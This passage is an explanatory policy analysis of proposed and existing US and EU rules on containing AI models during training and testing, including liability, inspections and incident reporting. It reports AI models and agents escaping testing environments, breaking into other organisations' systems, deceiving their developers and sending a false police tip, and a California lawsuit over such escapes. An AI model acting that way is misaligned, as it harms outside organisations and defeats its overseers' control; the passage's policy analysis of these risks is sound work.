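- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

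Most of the incidents of 2026 happened while developers were training or testing their models, so approval before release would come too late for them. The MONITOR Act might still help indirectly if the regulator refused to approve models from companies with a poor record of containment. The SAFE AI Act would do more before release, because evaluators inside a company could ask to see its network controls during training.

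Its liability rule could also change what a developer chooses to do. Suppose that keeping a set of tests offline costs $10 million and prevents $32 million of expected harm, of which $30 million would fall on other organisations and $2 million on the developer. Keeping them offline would benefit society overall, but a developer that considers only its own losses would leave them online, because it would be spending $10 million to save $2 million. If it had to compensate the other organisations, it would take the tests offline without a regulator ordering it to.

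Liability has limits because victims must discover the harm and trace it to a particular model before they can sue. In Anthropic's first incidents, the organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. No company could pay for a true catastrophe either, so the threat of a lawsuit is weaker than the worst risks warrant. These are reasons to combine liability with inspections and a duty to report incidents.

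Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Until then, each company would still decide for itself whether to train offline, and could reverse that decision.

### What existing law requires

No law in force in the United States or the European Union specifically requires developers to keep a model off the internet while training or testing it. Computer crime laws forbid breaking into other people's systems, but they were written for human intruders. The main American one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to intentional access, and a developer whose model broke into a company's systems during a badly configured test can argue that nobody intended the break-in.

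California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report certain critical incidents to the state, but the law defines these narrowly. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its own developer can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A false police tip would not qualify, and a break-in that hurt nobody might not either.

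Under the Act, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. A company that included offline training in its framework would be taking on a legal duty, though it could later change the framework if it published the change and its reasons. The risk of a fine may discourage companies from making specific promises.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among those risks but lets companies choose their own safeguards. Because the Act exempts research and testing, it is unclear how far these duties cover a model still in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit both the California law and the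 EU code, and includes sections on loss of control and reporting incidents to the authorities.

A court may act before Congress does. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents got out of their testing environments. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. If California wins, OpenAI could become the first developer legally required to contain its models, though its competitors could still choose whether to contain theirs.
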